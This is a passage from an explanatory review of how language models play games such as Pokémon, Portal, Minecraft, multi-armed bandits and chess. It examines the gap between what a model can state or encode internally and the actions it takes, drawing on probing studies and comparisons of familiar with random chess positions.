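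In *FireRed*, Fable 5 got as far as a person would in about two and a half to three hours, but in the fan-made game it got only as far as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes. In the fan-made game it wrote 905 times that something had blocked it, compared with 264 times in *FireRed*, and produced 80% more text. It updated its notes about equally often in both games. It learned to fight, catch Pokémon and save the game, and after losing to a fellow recruit it wrote a plan and won the rematch. But it walked past a Pokémon Center and could not find it more than 1,000 turns later, when it needed to go there for a task.

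Fable 5's memorised walkthroughs could account for much of this difference, but Hu warns that the fan-made game also begins with a harder maze, and each game was run only once. The fan-made game also isn't completely unfamiliar, since it shares its rules and some of its places with *FireRed*.

Hu's other comparisons support the same explanation less strongly. Fable 5 remembered only the broad outline of *Crystal* and failed to get past an early route in 763 turns. It remembered *Sapphire* in detail, and *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (2026) reports that it progressed faster there than in *FireRed*. But *Crystal* is a Game Boy Color game, while *FireRed* and *Sapphire* were made for a later console with a sharper screen, so Fable 5 may have done worse in *Crystal* partly because it could see the game less clearly.

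### Portal and Minecraft

In *Portal*, the player crosses a series of rooms by creating pairs of linked openings in the walls, floors and ceilings. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra completed the game in about 24 hours, making 3,336 tool calls and costing $571.18 at OpenAI's usual prices. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* (2026) describes the harness, which an enthusiast called CozyBlaze set up. The harness gave Astra screenshots and its character's position, and paused the game until Astra sent a sequence of inputs. The game then resumed to carry them out.

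With the pauses cut, the video lasts about two hours, so the game was paused for roughly eleven-twelfths of the run. Astra did not have to react quickly or work out its position from the picture, but it still had to aim the portals correctly and time each sequence of inputs. The rooms in *Portal* are the same for every player, and their solutions have been online for years. Astra may have remembered some and worked out others, and the completed game doesn't show how many of each.

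Minecraft generates a new landscape for each world, so a player cannot memorise a route, but the recipes and the main steps to the final enemy, a dragon, are always the same. In a 141-hour test by the evaluation company Vals AI, Astra got further towards the dragon than any earlier AI system. IT之家's *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra collected six blaze rods and three ender pearls, ingredients for the "eyes" that open the portal to the dragon. A portal can need up to twelve eyes, and six rods are exactly enough for twelve. This suggests that Astra was following the known recipe, but it still needed more pearls.

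Astra put these items in a chest at its camp, next to its bed. A creeper, a monster that explodes, then destroyed the chest and the bed. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* (2026) describes what followed as a loss of motivation. According to IT之家, Astra repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should carry important items and never leave them in an unprotected chest. Astra also mistook sugar cane for a creeper, and then reminded itself that the tall green thing ahead was sugar cane.

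Astra had already gathered these items once, so it had the knowledge and skill to start again. Its warnings to itself may have steered it towards safe activities, even if it didn't feel defeated. Something similar happened to Gemini 2.5 Pro in Pokémon when its team was low on health. It kept reasoning about the need to heal or escape, and for stretches it stopped using its route-planning tool. To show a gap between what Astra knew and what it did, a tester would have had to ask it, while it was farming potatoes, what it should do next to reach the dragon.

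An AI system can also make progress in Minecraft without written knowledge. Google DeepMind's Dreamer learned to collect diamonds by predicting the results of its actions, without anyone showing it how to play, according to Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*.

### Separating knowledge from sight and software

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unfinished run and Fable 5's completed one differed in the model, its vision, the harness and the version of Pokémon. Walkthroughs of the original games were online long before either model existed, so new information about the game is unlikely to explain the improvement. The completed games show that recent models can finish a familiar game from pictures alone, but not how much the models relied on what they remembered.

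Comparing final results also cannot separate better vision from better planning or better notes. Harness settings alone can have a large effect, and OpenAI roughly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing them. Pokémon runs are so long and expensive that researchers rarely repeat them, and nobody has systematically run the older Claude models in the newer harness.

Hu has proposed a better test, in which the model plays *FireRed* with the same graphics and rules but a rearranged map. A tester could run both the normal and rearranged games from screenshots alone, and then again with exact positions supplied as text. If the new map slowed the model about equally in both conditions, the likely cause would be the loss of remembered geography. If supplying the positions removed most of the slowdown, the memorised map had probably been making up for weak vision.

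## Small games in which what a model knows and what it does are recorded separately

A game of NetHack or Pokémon takes thousands of moves, and a bad move can come from poor vision, lost notes or a forgotten fact. Researchers have therefore also tested models on games so small that the researchers can calculate the best choice at every step and compare it with both what the model writes and what it does. One of the simplest is the multi-armed bandit.

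### Bandits and the upper confidence bound

A multi-armed bandit is a game named after the slot machine, an old name for which is "one-armed bandit". The player has several buttons, each of which gives a random reward around a fixed average that the player does not know. The goal is to collect as much as possible in a limited number of presses. A button that gave a low reward once may still have a high average, so the player has to balance exploitation, which means pressing the button that has done best so far, against exploration, which means trying the others to learn more about them.

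The upper confidence bound rule gives every button a score and always presses the one with the highest:

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far, n is the number of times the player has pressed this button, and ln is the natural logarithm. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the player presses the button more often and grows slowly while the player presses the others. A button the player has never pressed has an infinite score, so the player starts by trying each one once.

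Suppose a player has made 12 presses on three buttons.

| Button | Average reward | Presses | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.60 | 8 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| Green | 0.50 | 3 | 1.29 | 1.79 |
| Blue | 0.20 | 1 | 2.23 | 2.43 |

A greedy player would press red, which has the best average, but a player following the rule presses blue, because a single low reward is weak evidence about blue's true average. If blue now gives a reward of 0.10, its average drops to 0.15 and its bonus to 1.60, for a score of 1.75. Green's score has risen to 1.81, so the player presses green next.

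### What Gemma2 calculated and what it chose

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, April 2025) tested Google's open Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on games in which the model presses buttons for rewards. Each game lasted 50 presses, and the prompt listed the earlier presses and their rewards. With ten buttons, the 27B model tried 6.5 on average and the 2B model tried four. Neither tried many new buttons after the first ten presses. When the models had to answer without reasoning, all three sizes tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

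The 2B model also tended to choose whichever button appeared most often in its history, even when that button gave low rewards. It did so 96% of the time in one test, compared with 14% for the 27B model.

To separate knowing from doing, Schmied and colleagues told the 27B model to write down the upper confidence bound algorithm at every step, calculate each button's score and choose accordingly. It played 64 bandits for 50 steps each, making 3,200 decisions. The model's arithmetic was approximate, so they counted a calculation as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button.

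By that standard, 87% of the calculations were correct, or 89% according to the paper's appendix. When the calculation was correct, the model pressed the highest-scoring button only 21% of the time. It instead chose greedily 58% of the time (64% according to the paper's introduction), pressing the button with the highest score among those it had already tried.

Under that definition, a choice can count as greedy only while some button remains untried. Once a player has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is also the best overall, and Schmied and colleagues count pressing it as optimal. In every greedy case, then, the model went back to a familiar button when it should have tried a new one. Another of their experiments supports this reading, because the 27B model did almost as well as the upper confidence bound rule when the harness made it press every button once at the start.

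### Whether a correct formula is usable knowledge

A model might write the formula correctly without understanding it. Schmied and colleagues print a reply from the 27B model that somewhat supports this objection. The model had pressed only blue and green, 11 times in total. It wrote the correct formula and gave blue a score of 1.17, green 1.47 and every other button infinity. (The formula gives 1.58 and 1.75 with the averages the model had used.) It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green.

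Its explanation was also confused. It wrote that green scored higher than blue because more presses had made green's average more reliable, but the bonus is larger for the button with fewer presses. It wrote that the untried buttons had priority, but then added that green's score was high enough to justify another try.

The model chose green, which matches the last conclusion it wrote. Its mistake came one step earlier, when it ranked 1.47 above infinity. At least in this reply, then, the gap is between two steps in its reasoning rather than between its reasoning and its action. The model resembles Ryle's player, who can recite every chess maxim and still play stupidly.

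The test of correctness is also easy to pass while some buttons are untried, because a model that writes "infinity" next to those buttons has identified the right ones, whatever it calculates for the rest. The 87% may therefore partly reflect recall of this convention, and not just the ability to calculate the scores. The experiment is good evidence that the model failed to apply a rule it had just written down, but weaker evidence that it understood which button was best and pressed another.

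In *Agentic Large Language Models*, Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues describe the knowing-doing gap in general as a model failing to carry out an algorithm that it can write correctly. They suggest having a separate program run the algorithm. This would work for a bandit, because the rule determines every press. It would not help a player who has no complete algorithm to write down, as is usual in NetHack.

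### Training a model on its own reasoning

Schmied and colleagues tried to improve the models' choices with reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning, presses a button and receives a reward. Training makes the reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards more likely, without anyone showing the model a correct solution. They trained the 2B and 9B models on 512 different bandits so that the models could not memorise which button paid best.

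Both models lost less reward than before, compared with always pressing the best button. The share of the ten buttons that the 2B model tried also rose by about 12 percentage points. It copied the most frequent button less often, but still tended to do so when the history contained many repetitions. An extra reward of 1 for each new button raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%. Ordinary rewards had probably encouraged exploration too weakly, because the benefit of trying a new button often comes many presses later.

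These gains depended on the written reasoning. A 2B model trained to answer without reasoning barely reached the level of an untrained one that reasoned first. Raising the reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought the trained 2B model to the level of the trained 9B model.

The gains in tic-tac-toe were larger. Schmied and colleagues scored a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The 2B model's average rose from 0.15 to 0.75 against a random opponent. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game (−0.95) to drawing (0). The prompt listed the legal moves in these games. Without that list, the trained model averaged only 0.45 against the random opponent, so it still had trouble working out which squares were free.

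Tic-tac-toe also has few positions. Each of its nine squares is empty or holds one of two marks, so there are at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, most of which never occur in a game. The model may therefore have learned good replies to particular positions. A disguised version of the game would better test whether it had learned to plan.

After reinforcement learning, the models explored less than the upper confidence bound rule does. Imitation worked better. When Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B model on 32,000 games played by an expert program using such a rule, the model did about as well as the expert. Even a small model can therefore learn to explore properly from enough examples of the right behaviour.

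Schmied and colleagues measured the gap between calculation and choice only in the 27B model but trained only the two smaller models, so they did not show directly that training narrows the gap. In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took the same measurement before and after training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan and then following it. On bandits with three buttons, the share of correct calculations that led to the correct choice rose from 41.6% to 50.3%.

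This suggests that a habit of following plans can carry over between tasks. But for a model this small, the main problem was a lack of knowledge. It calculated correctly in only 13.7% of steps before training and 16.5% afterwards. A random guess would name the right button a third of the time, so the model must often have failed to produce a usable calculation.

### Reading a belief from a model's internal activity

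The bandit tests depend on what a model writes, but a model may hold information it does not write down. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for such information inside three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). They used games of incomplete information, in which the player has to infer something hidden.

In the simplest game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B, and the prompt states the payoff for every combination. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model has to estimate from earlier rounds. The researchers also used a poker game with hidden cards and The Chameleon, a party game in which players give one-word clues to a secret word while one player who doesn't know the word tries to blend in.

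As a model processes a prompt, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Sobotka and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its action, in thousands of games whose hidden facts they knew. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, to estimate, for example, how often the opponent plays A. They tested the probe on games they had not used to fit it.

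Sobotka and colleagues call the probe's estimate the model's internal belief, a technical term for the most accurate estimate that such a weighted sum can extract. They also asked each model to state its own estimate, which they call its verbal belief.

The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five tasks. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder method that compared the activations with the model's representation of each possible word. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in medicine. A probe distinguished hazardous from harmless cases almost perfectly, but the model's answers identified only 45.1% of the hazards.

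The internal beliefs were less reliable when the inference took several steps. In one test, the opponent belonged to one of two types. The probes for the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time when each type had a single strategy. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had different strategies for red and blue rounds. In longer games, the beliefs also changed too little in response to new evidence.

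A probe might do the inference itself, using facts that the model has merely stored. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula directly to the record of each game. This formula identified the opponent's type no better than chance, while the probe did clearly better, so the model must have done some of the inference. But the formula was almost as good as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which requires little more than counting the opponent's earlier moves.

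### From beliefs to actions

The model's best action depends on what it expects the opponent to do. Suppose the model earns 8 points if both players choose A, and nothing if it chooses A and the opponent chooses B. If the model chooses B, it earns 3 points when the opponent chooses A and 5 when the opponent chooses B. If the opponent plays A 70% of the time, A is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 points on average and B is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6. If the opponent plays A only 30% of the time, A is worth 2.4 and B is worth 4.4, so the model should choose B.

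Sobotka and colleagues calculated the best action for each decoded belief in the two-action game. In about 95% of games, that action had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. This figure counts even small gains, but the average gain was large. Llama's play covered 34.4% of the distance between random and perfect play, while acting optimally on its decoded beliefs would have covered about 97.5%.

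Part of the explanation is that Llama preferred the letter A. It often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when that action was called A, but a much lower and widely varying probability when it was called B. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first. The prompt also told the models to reply with a single letter, so they had to compare the payoffs without writing out any reasoning.

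The belief in these results is an estimate of how often the opponent plays A. Anyone can get this estimate by counting moves in the prompt, so the results do not depend on the models having a hidden belief. The 95% therefore shows that the models made poor use of the information they were given. The researchers found the same pattern when they used the models' own stated estimates, which is stronger evidence of a knowing-doing gap.

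Putting the belief in the prompt changed the models' choices considerably and weakened their preference for A, but it did not consistently raise their payoffs. It should have helped if the models had simply failed to bring the belief to mind, so the weak point is likely the next step, working out what each action is worth given the belief.

Sobotka and colleagues also altered a model's activations to push it towards a different belief about its opponent. In the two-action game, this moved the model's choices in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance. The decoded belief therefore influences the action, though often only weakly.

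A model can also play well when a probe can decode almost nothing about its opponent's type. In the hardest version of the opponent-type test, the two types had different payoffs, and the model had to work out each type's strategy from them. The probes were least accurate in this version, but Llama chose the best response to its actual opponent 94% of the time, more often than in the easier versions. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out the opponent's type.

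### How reasoning changes the choice

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model can reason before it acts. The researchers showed gpt-oss-20b the whole of a small grid as text, and it had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step, they compared the action it chose after reasoning with the one it chose when forced to choose immediately.

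One study used probes to decode where the model placed itself on the grid, and used the model's choices to infer how much it valued each position. It then measured how much less valuable each action was than the best action given the decoded belief. The average loss fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 with it. But in situations the probe had not been fitted on, the share of positions it decoded exactly also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%. Reasoning seems to have improved how the model used the information without making the information easier to decode.

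The size of the improvement is uncertain. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of the model's immediate actions and 45.2% of its actions after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The clearest examples of a gap between knowledge and action are three cases in which the model walked into a wall but, when asked separately, correctly reported that the way was blocked. Okcu and colleagues present these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often this happens.

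Changing the written reasoning had a much stronger effect than changing the activations. When the researchers added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it every time its confidence in its first choice was below 70%. Even at 95% confidence or more, it switched in 62.5% of cases. Pushing the activations towards a chosen action worked only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push of the same size. The researchers tried only a few ways of changing the activations, so others might work better. The results fit the Gemma2 reply, in which the model acted on the wrong conclusion it had just written.

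### Whether stronger models show the same gap

Most of these experiments used small or medium-sized open models, partly because probing requires access to a model's activations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer for their closed models. Researchers can still compare what a closed model states with what it does. Sobotka and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, and with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering.

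GPT-5.4 mini acted on its stated beliefs far better than the open models did. In the two-action game, choosing the best action for those beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games. With a third action, that share rose to 28.1%. A game with three actions for each player has nine possible outcomes instead of four, so the model has more to calculate before it can act on its beliefs.

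The two reasoning models mostly lost the preference for a particular letter, and their stated beliefs were much more accurate in almost all the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its beliefs about the opponent as it reasoned, which may have helped it act on them. But Sobotka and colleagues compared payoffs only for GPT-5.4 mini, so their results do not show how much of the gap remains when a strong model reasons first.

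The 95% figure is a poor guide to stronger models, and a model that succeeds in the simplest games may still fail in harder ones. Rada and Lisý's results for Nim and Connect Four show the same contrast between simpler and harder games in models that reason.

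## Chess: opening positions against random boards

People have written books about chess for centuries, and databases hold millions of games, so the common opening positions will appear many times in a language model's training data. But there are around 10⁴³ possible positions, and most games soon reach one that no database contains. A tester can therefore compare a model's play on familiar and unfamiliar boards under the same rules.

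Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) compared opening positions with random boards in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, using 1,500 positions. They take their distinction between memorisation and generalisation from François Chollet.

### Three kinds of position

AI companies do not publish their training data, so Pleiss and colleagues estimated what the models had seen from a database of master games on the chess website Lichess. It covers more than 2.7 million games played since 1952. They collected 500 positions of each kind:

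- Familiar positions come from well-known openings and occur at least 1,000 times in the database.
- Shuffled positions result from ten random legal moves by each side from the start of a game. The database contains none of them, but they still have nearly all their pieces and much of the usual pawn structure.
- Random boards have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side scattered over the squares. Few could arise in a real game.

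The model received each position in FEN, a format that lists the pieces row by row in a line of text. It had to reply with one move and a justification of at most three sentences.

### Centipawn loss

A centipawn is one hundredth of the value of a pawn. To judge a move, Pleiss and colleagues had Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, evaluate the position before and after it from the moving player's side:

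centipawn loss = evaluation before − evaluation after

If Stockfish puts a player 50 centipawns ahead before a move and 30 behind after it, the move loses 80. The best move loses nothing. A move that loses less than 10 is about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. Negative results count as 0, and the maximum is 1,000, slightly more than the value of a queen.

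An illegal move also scores 1,000, because the researchers treat it as an immediate loss, like a move that allows checkmate. If they had left illegal moves out of the average, a model could have improved its score by failing to produce a legal move in the hardest positions.

The penalty also means that the average loss combines illegal moves with weak legal ones. At minimal reasoning effort, GPT-5 averaged a loss of 838 on random boards. It played illegal moves on 65% of them, which contributed 650 of the 838. Its legal moves, the other 35%, lost 537 on average and contributed the remaining 188. A player who picks legal moves at random never incurs the penalty, which is partly why GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 at minimal effort scored worse than random play on every kind of position, except for GPT-5 on familiar ones.

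### How often the models broke the rules

| Model and setting | Familiar | Shuffled | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate effort | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |

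The table shows the share of illegal moves. Each model wrote its move twice, once in standard notation (Nf3) and once as a pair of squares (g1f3). The GPT rows use the pairs of squares, and the Claude and Gemini rows use standard notation. Notation made little difference to the GPT results.

Average losses rose in the same order. Gemini lost 14.0 centipawns on familiar positions, 207.2 on shuffled ones and 728.6 on random boards, while Claude lost 34.8, 434.1 and 829.7. When Pleiss and colleagues counted only legal moves, GPT-5 at minimal effort lost about a quarter as much as random play on familiar positions. Without substantial reasoning, none of the GPT models did better than random play on random boards.

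On one random board, White is in check but has a pawn one step from becoming a queen. The best move is to step out of check with the king, after which Black cannot stop the pawn. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn, leaving the king in check. GPT-5 at minimal effort made a capture elsewhere, which also left the king in check. At moderate effort, it made a legal capture that ended the check but gave up the win, a move 992 centipawns worse than the best one.

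### Why illegal moves are the stronger evidence

Centipawn loss could rise on random boards simply because they are harder. Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, lost an average of 3.9 centipawns in the kind of position it played best and 53.7 in the kind it played worst. That ratio of about 14 is close to the ratio of 16 between GPT-5's losses on random and familiar boards at minimal effort. But Leela's training games also began from the normal starting position, so random boards may have been unfamiliar to Leela as well as difficult.

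Making legal moves depends much less on chess skill. To check that a move is legal, a player must confirm that the piece moves that way, that nothing blocks it and that the player's own king will not be in check afterwards. Pleiss and colleagues argue that anyone who has learned these rules should need more time on an unfamiliar board but still obey them.

The random boards do make legal moves harder to find, however. The player to move was in check on 54.0% of them, compared with 0.4% of familiar positions and 3.4% of shuffled ones. A player in check can make only the few moves that end it. Depending on the model, positions in check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on random boards. GPT-5 at moderate effort made illegal moves on 21.9% of the random boards where it was in check and on only 0.9% of the others.

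The rise in illegal moves from familiar to shuffled positions is therefore better evidence that familiarity matters. Shuffled positions have almost as many pieces as familiar ones and slightly more legal moves, 31 on average instead of 26. Gemini made illegal moves in 41 of the 500 shuffled positions, compared with one on familiar positions. Only 17 of the shuffled positions involve check, so at least 24 of the illegal moves had nothing to do with being in check. In a familiar opening position, a model can play a legal move by repeating one it has seen there, without checking the rules.

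Claude's illegal-move rate of 72.0% on random boards also partly reflects the test's limit on answer length. Pleiss and colleagues cut its answers off at 1,024 tokens, which affected 200 of its 500 random boards and only one other position. In every truncated answer, Claude had started to reason in writing, although the prompt asked only for the move and a short justification. Without the truncated answers, the rate falls to 54.3%. That figure is probably too low, since Claude seems to have started reasoning on the boards it found hardest.

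Some errors may also come from misreading the board. A model that misreads where a bishop stands can apply the rules correctly and still give a wrong answer. Misreading may be more likely on random boards, because their FEN lines may break into less familiar tokens than those of common openings. The researchers tested two ways of writing the move but only one way of showing the position.

They also did not test people on these boards, but they cite an experiment in which novices and experts had to detect checks in familiar and unfamiliar notation. Both groups were slower with the unfamiliar notation, but their error rates stayed below 1%. That task was much simpler than choosing a move on a full board. People who had to answer at a glance might also overlook a check, and they would be a fairer comparison for models at their lowest reasoning settings.

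Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) measures move quality in a different set of new positions, taken from games that began with six random moves by each side. Five people rated between 1700 and 2400 each tried 20 puzzles and found the best move in 40% to 75% of them, usually after several minutes' thought. The best of the leading models scored below 40% when Epoch AI published the test in December 2025. Skilled people therefore also miss many of the best moves in positions far less strange than random boards.

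### Whether reasoning amplifies memorisation

Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to moderate improved its play on all three kinds of position. The table gives its average centipawn loss in standard notation, partly calculated from the percentages that Pleiss and colleagues report.

| Position | Minimal effort | Moderate effort | Reduction | Tokens used at moderate effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
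| Familiar | 51 | 11.7 | 40 (77%) | 3,426 |
| Shuffled | 493 | 72 | 420 (85%) | 11,800 |
| Random | 846 | 298.8 | 547 (65%) | 16,953 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. The loss on random boards was about 16 times the loss on familiar positions at minimal effort and about 25 times at moderate effort. They calculate that each 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced the loss by 22.5% on familiar positions but by only 3.8% on random boards.

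The wider ratio depends on a very small difference in familiar positions. If GPT-5 had lost 18 centipawns there instead of 11.7, the ratio would have stayed near 16, and six centipawns hardly matter in a game. When moves are written as pairs of squares, the ratio grows from 15 to 31, although the losses themselves are similar.

The per-token calculation was almost bound to favour familiar positions, because a loss can fall by at most 100% and GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens on each random board. Even perfect play there would have produced a figure of only 5.9% per 1,000 tokens, far below the 22.5% for familiar positions. Measured in centipawns, each 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by about 12 on familiar positions and 32 on random boards. That comparison is biased the other way, because GPT-5 had little room to improve on familiar positions.

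Reasoning produced its largest percentage reduction on shuffled positions, none of which appear in the master database. If it mainly helped the model retrieve known moves, it should have helped most with familiar positions. Reasoning also eliminated illegal moves on these positions and cut them from 65.0% to 12.4% on random boards, where the model could not have remembered the answer. The model may well have remembered general advice, such as looking for captures, and applied it to the new board, but that is a form of generalisation.

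GPT-5 still played random boards badly at moderate reasoning effort, losing the equivalent of about a knight or bishop per move. Reasoning appears to have reduced the disadvantage of an unfamiliar board without removing it.

The same experiment also weakens the paper's conclusion that progress on unfamiliar positions is slowing. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 at minimal effort, the average loss fell by 70% on familiar positions, 11% on shuffled ones and 6% on random boards. But minimal effort leaves out much of what was new in GPT-5. Raising the same model to moderate effort reduced its loss on random boards by 65%.

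### Whole games against a random player

Choosing one move does not show whether a model can finish a game. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, December 2025) tested more than 50 models, each playing 30 games as Black against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Random moves quickly take a game away from known openings, much as they do in the shuffled positions.

On each turn, the model could ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves or make a move. It did not see the earlier moves. It lost if it failed three times in a row to give a valid action or used ten exchanges without moving. The game was a draw if neither side had won after 100 moves each.

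Only reasoning models scored above 50%, counting a draw as half a win. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, while the others won 0.7%. Most losses by the weaker models came from invalid replies rather than checkmate. GPT-4o followed the instructions in all 30 games but won only one and drew 27. Its games lasted 195 half-moves on average, close to the limit of 200. Since it had access to the legal moves on request, its difficulty was in using them to checkmate an opponent with no plan.

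OpenAI's o3 won every game at medium effort. Kolasani and colleagues then tested o3 at low effort against a chess program with adjustable strength and estimated its Elo rating at 758 on Chess.com's scale, slightly above the site's average. On an Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%.

Small changes in the harness had large effects. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low effort, scored 73.3% in the normal setup. When the harness put the board and the legal moves in the prompt, so that the model only had to move, it scored 96.7%. Changing only the board format to FEN raised its score to 95.0%. Removing the list of legal moves lowered the score of Grok 3 Mini, a model from xAI, from 61.7% to 36.7%, but o4-mini did better without the list, at 86.7%. With 30 games per setting, differences of a few points mean little, but these are much larger. A model that loses to a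 random player may therefore understand chess better than its result suggests.

### What training on chess adds

Transformers, the type of neural network that general models use, can learn to play chess well, so the weak results of general models do not come from a basic limit of the transformer. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), whose work Pleiss and colleagues discuss, trained transformers on positions from 10 million games, with Stockfish's estimates of how good each legal move was. The largest, with 270 million parameters, played by estimating the value of every legal move and choosing the best, without looking ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess, well above that of most human players.

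That network could play well on boards it had never seen, so it had not just memorised positions. But Stockfish produced the estimates by looking ahead, and training stored some of the results of that search in the network. In addition, the test positions came from human games. Pleiss and colleagues suggest testing the network on random boards, which would show whether intensive chess training closes the gap.

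Training a general language model by reward has worked less well. Hwang and colleagues (2025; also described by Pleiss and colleagues) rewarded language models for each move according to how highly a separate chess-trained network rated it. All the models stopped improving far below expert level. Hwang and colleagues suggest the models had learned too little about chess in their original training for rewards to make up the difference. Reinforcement learning had taught a small Gemma2 model to draw regularly at tic-tac-toe, but chess has vastly more positions and requires longer plans.

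A model can also solve chess puzzles without being able to say anything about chess, much like Ryle's boy who learned the game by watching and could not state the rules. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained KinGPT, a model with 25 million parameters, on 13.4 million positions paired with their best moves. KinGPT found a correct move in 84.6% of positions from checkmate puzzles. ChessGPT, which has about 120 times as many parameters and was trained on chess games and writing about chess, did so in 27.9%.

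Tang attributes the high score to pattern matching. KinGPT was not repeating stored answers, because its main training puzzles did not include the test positions, but both sets came from the same collection. A version trained only on positions from whole games found 2.2% of the correct moves and made legal moves in 28.3% of positions. That version trained on about 1/240 as many positions, so the comparison does not show that training on games is worse than training on puzzles.

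Some chess-trained models depend on outside help with the rules. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that its 8-billion-parameter model plays well when the prompt lists the legal moves and poorly when it does not, and suggests that the model may rely on memorisation. Tang gave RedPajama 3B, a general model, up to ten attempts per position while a chess program rejected illegal or poor moves and explained why. Its rate of legal moves rose to 95.3%, compared with 50.8% for ten attempts without feedback.

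In October 2026 researchers at Princeton released Queen, a language model that can explain its moves and has a rating of 2697. It contains a network taken from Leela Chess Zero, which evaluates the board and passes its assessment to the language model. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) reports that the language model alone lost all 32 of its games, so most of the playing ability was in the chess network. The 514 rating may understate the language model's own ability, since it had learned to rely on the network's assessment.

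### How the models of late 2026 play

The newest models play full games far better than the models in either main study. The website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* estimates their strength from games against chess programs and other language models. It gives a player that moves at random a fixed rating of 400.

| Model and setting | Rating (95% range) | Games | Legal at first attempt |
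|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 (2038 to 2449) | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 (1895 to 2096) | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 (1637 to 2098) | 11 | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium | 1866 (1662 to 2069) | 27 | 97.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | 328 (176 to 480) | 20 | 92.4% |
| GPT-5, medium | 1085 (688 to 1482) | 22 | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 201 (112 to 289) | 214 | 91.9% |
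| Claude Opus 4.6, medium | 1174 (551 to 1798) | 5 | 95.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no thinking | 7 (−271 to 285) | 9 | 93.4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's rating is roughly that of a strong club player. The ranges are wide because most models have played few games, so the order at the top is uncertain.

At the lowest settings, which Pleiss and colleagues used to compare companies, three older models in the table (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6) have estimated ratings below that of the random player. At medium effort, all three rate far above it. The study's figures for Claude and Gemini, including those on random boards, therefore describe how these models play when they have almost no chance to think.

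More effort does not always raise a model's rating. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, has a rating of 523 at low effort and 501 at its highest setting, below GPT-5 at medium effort.

Illegal moves can still decide games for the strongest models. A model whose moves are legal 99.5% of the time has about an 18% chance of attempting at least one illegal move in a 40-move game. The website allows one retry before it declares the game lost, but with no retry the model would lose nearly a fifth of its games this way.

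A model playing at this level has to handle unfamiliar positions, because its games leave the recorded openings early. Those positions still have ordinary pawn structures and sensibly placed pieces, which random boards lack. The ratings therefore show that the newest models can generalise to new positions in normal games, but they don't measure play on random boards.

Newer models do not always play better chess. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, released in September 2023, has a rating of 1643 over 118 games without any reasoning, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort. The chat version of GPT-3.5 has a rating of −500. The website's prompt includes all the moves played so far, so the Instruct model can continue the game as it would continue a written record, which is close to what it was trained to do. A random board has no such record. Pleiss and colleagues tested only the chat version, so it is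 unknown whether the Instruct model's skill depends on the record.

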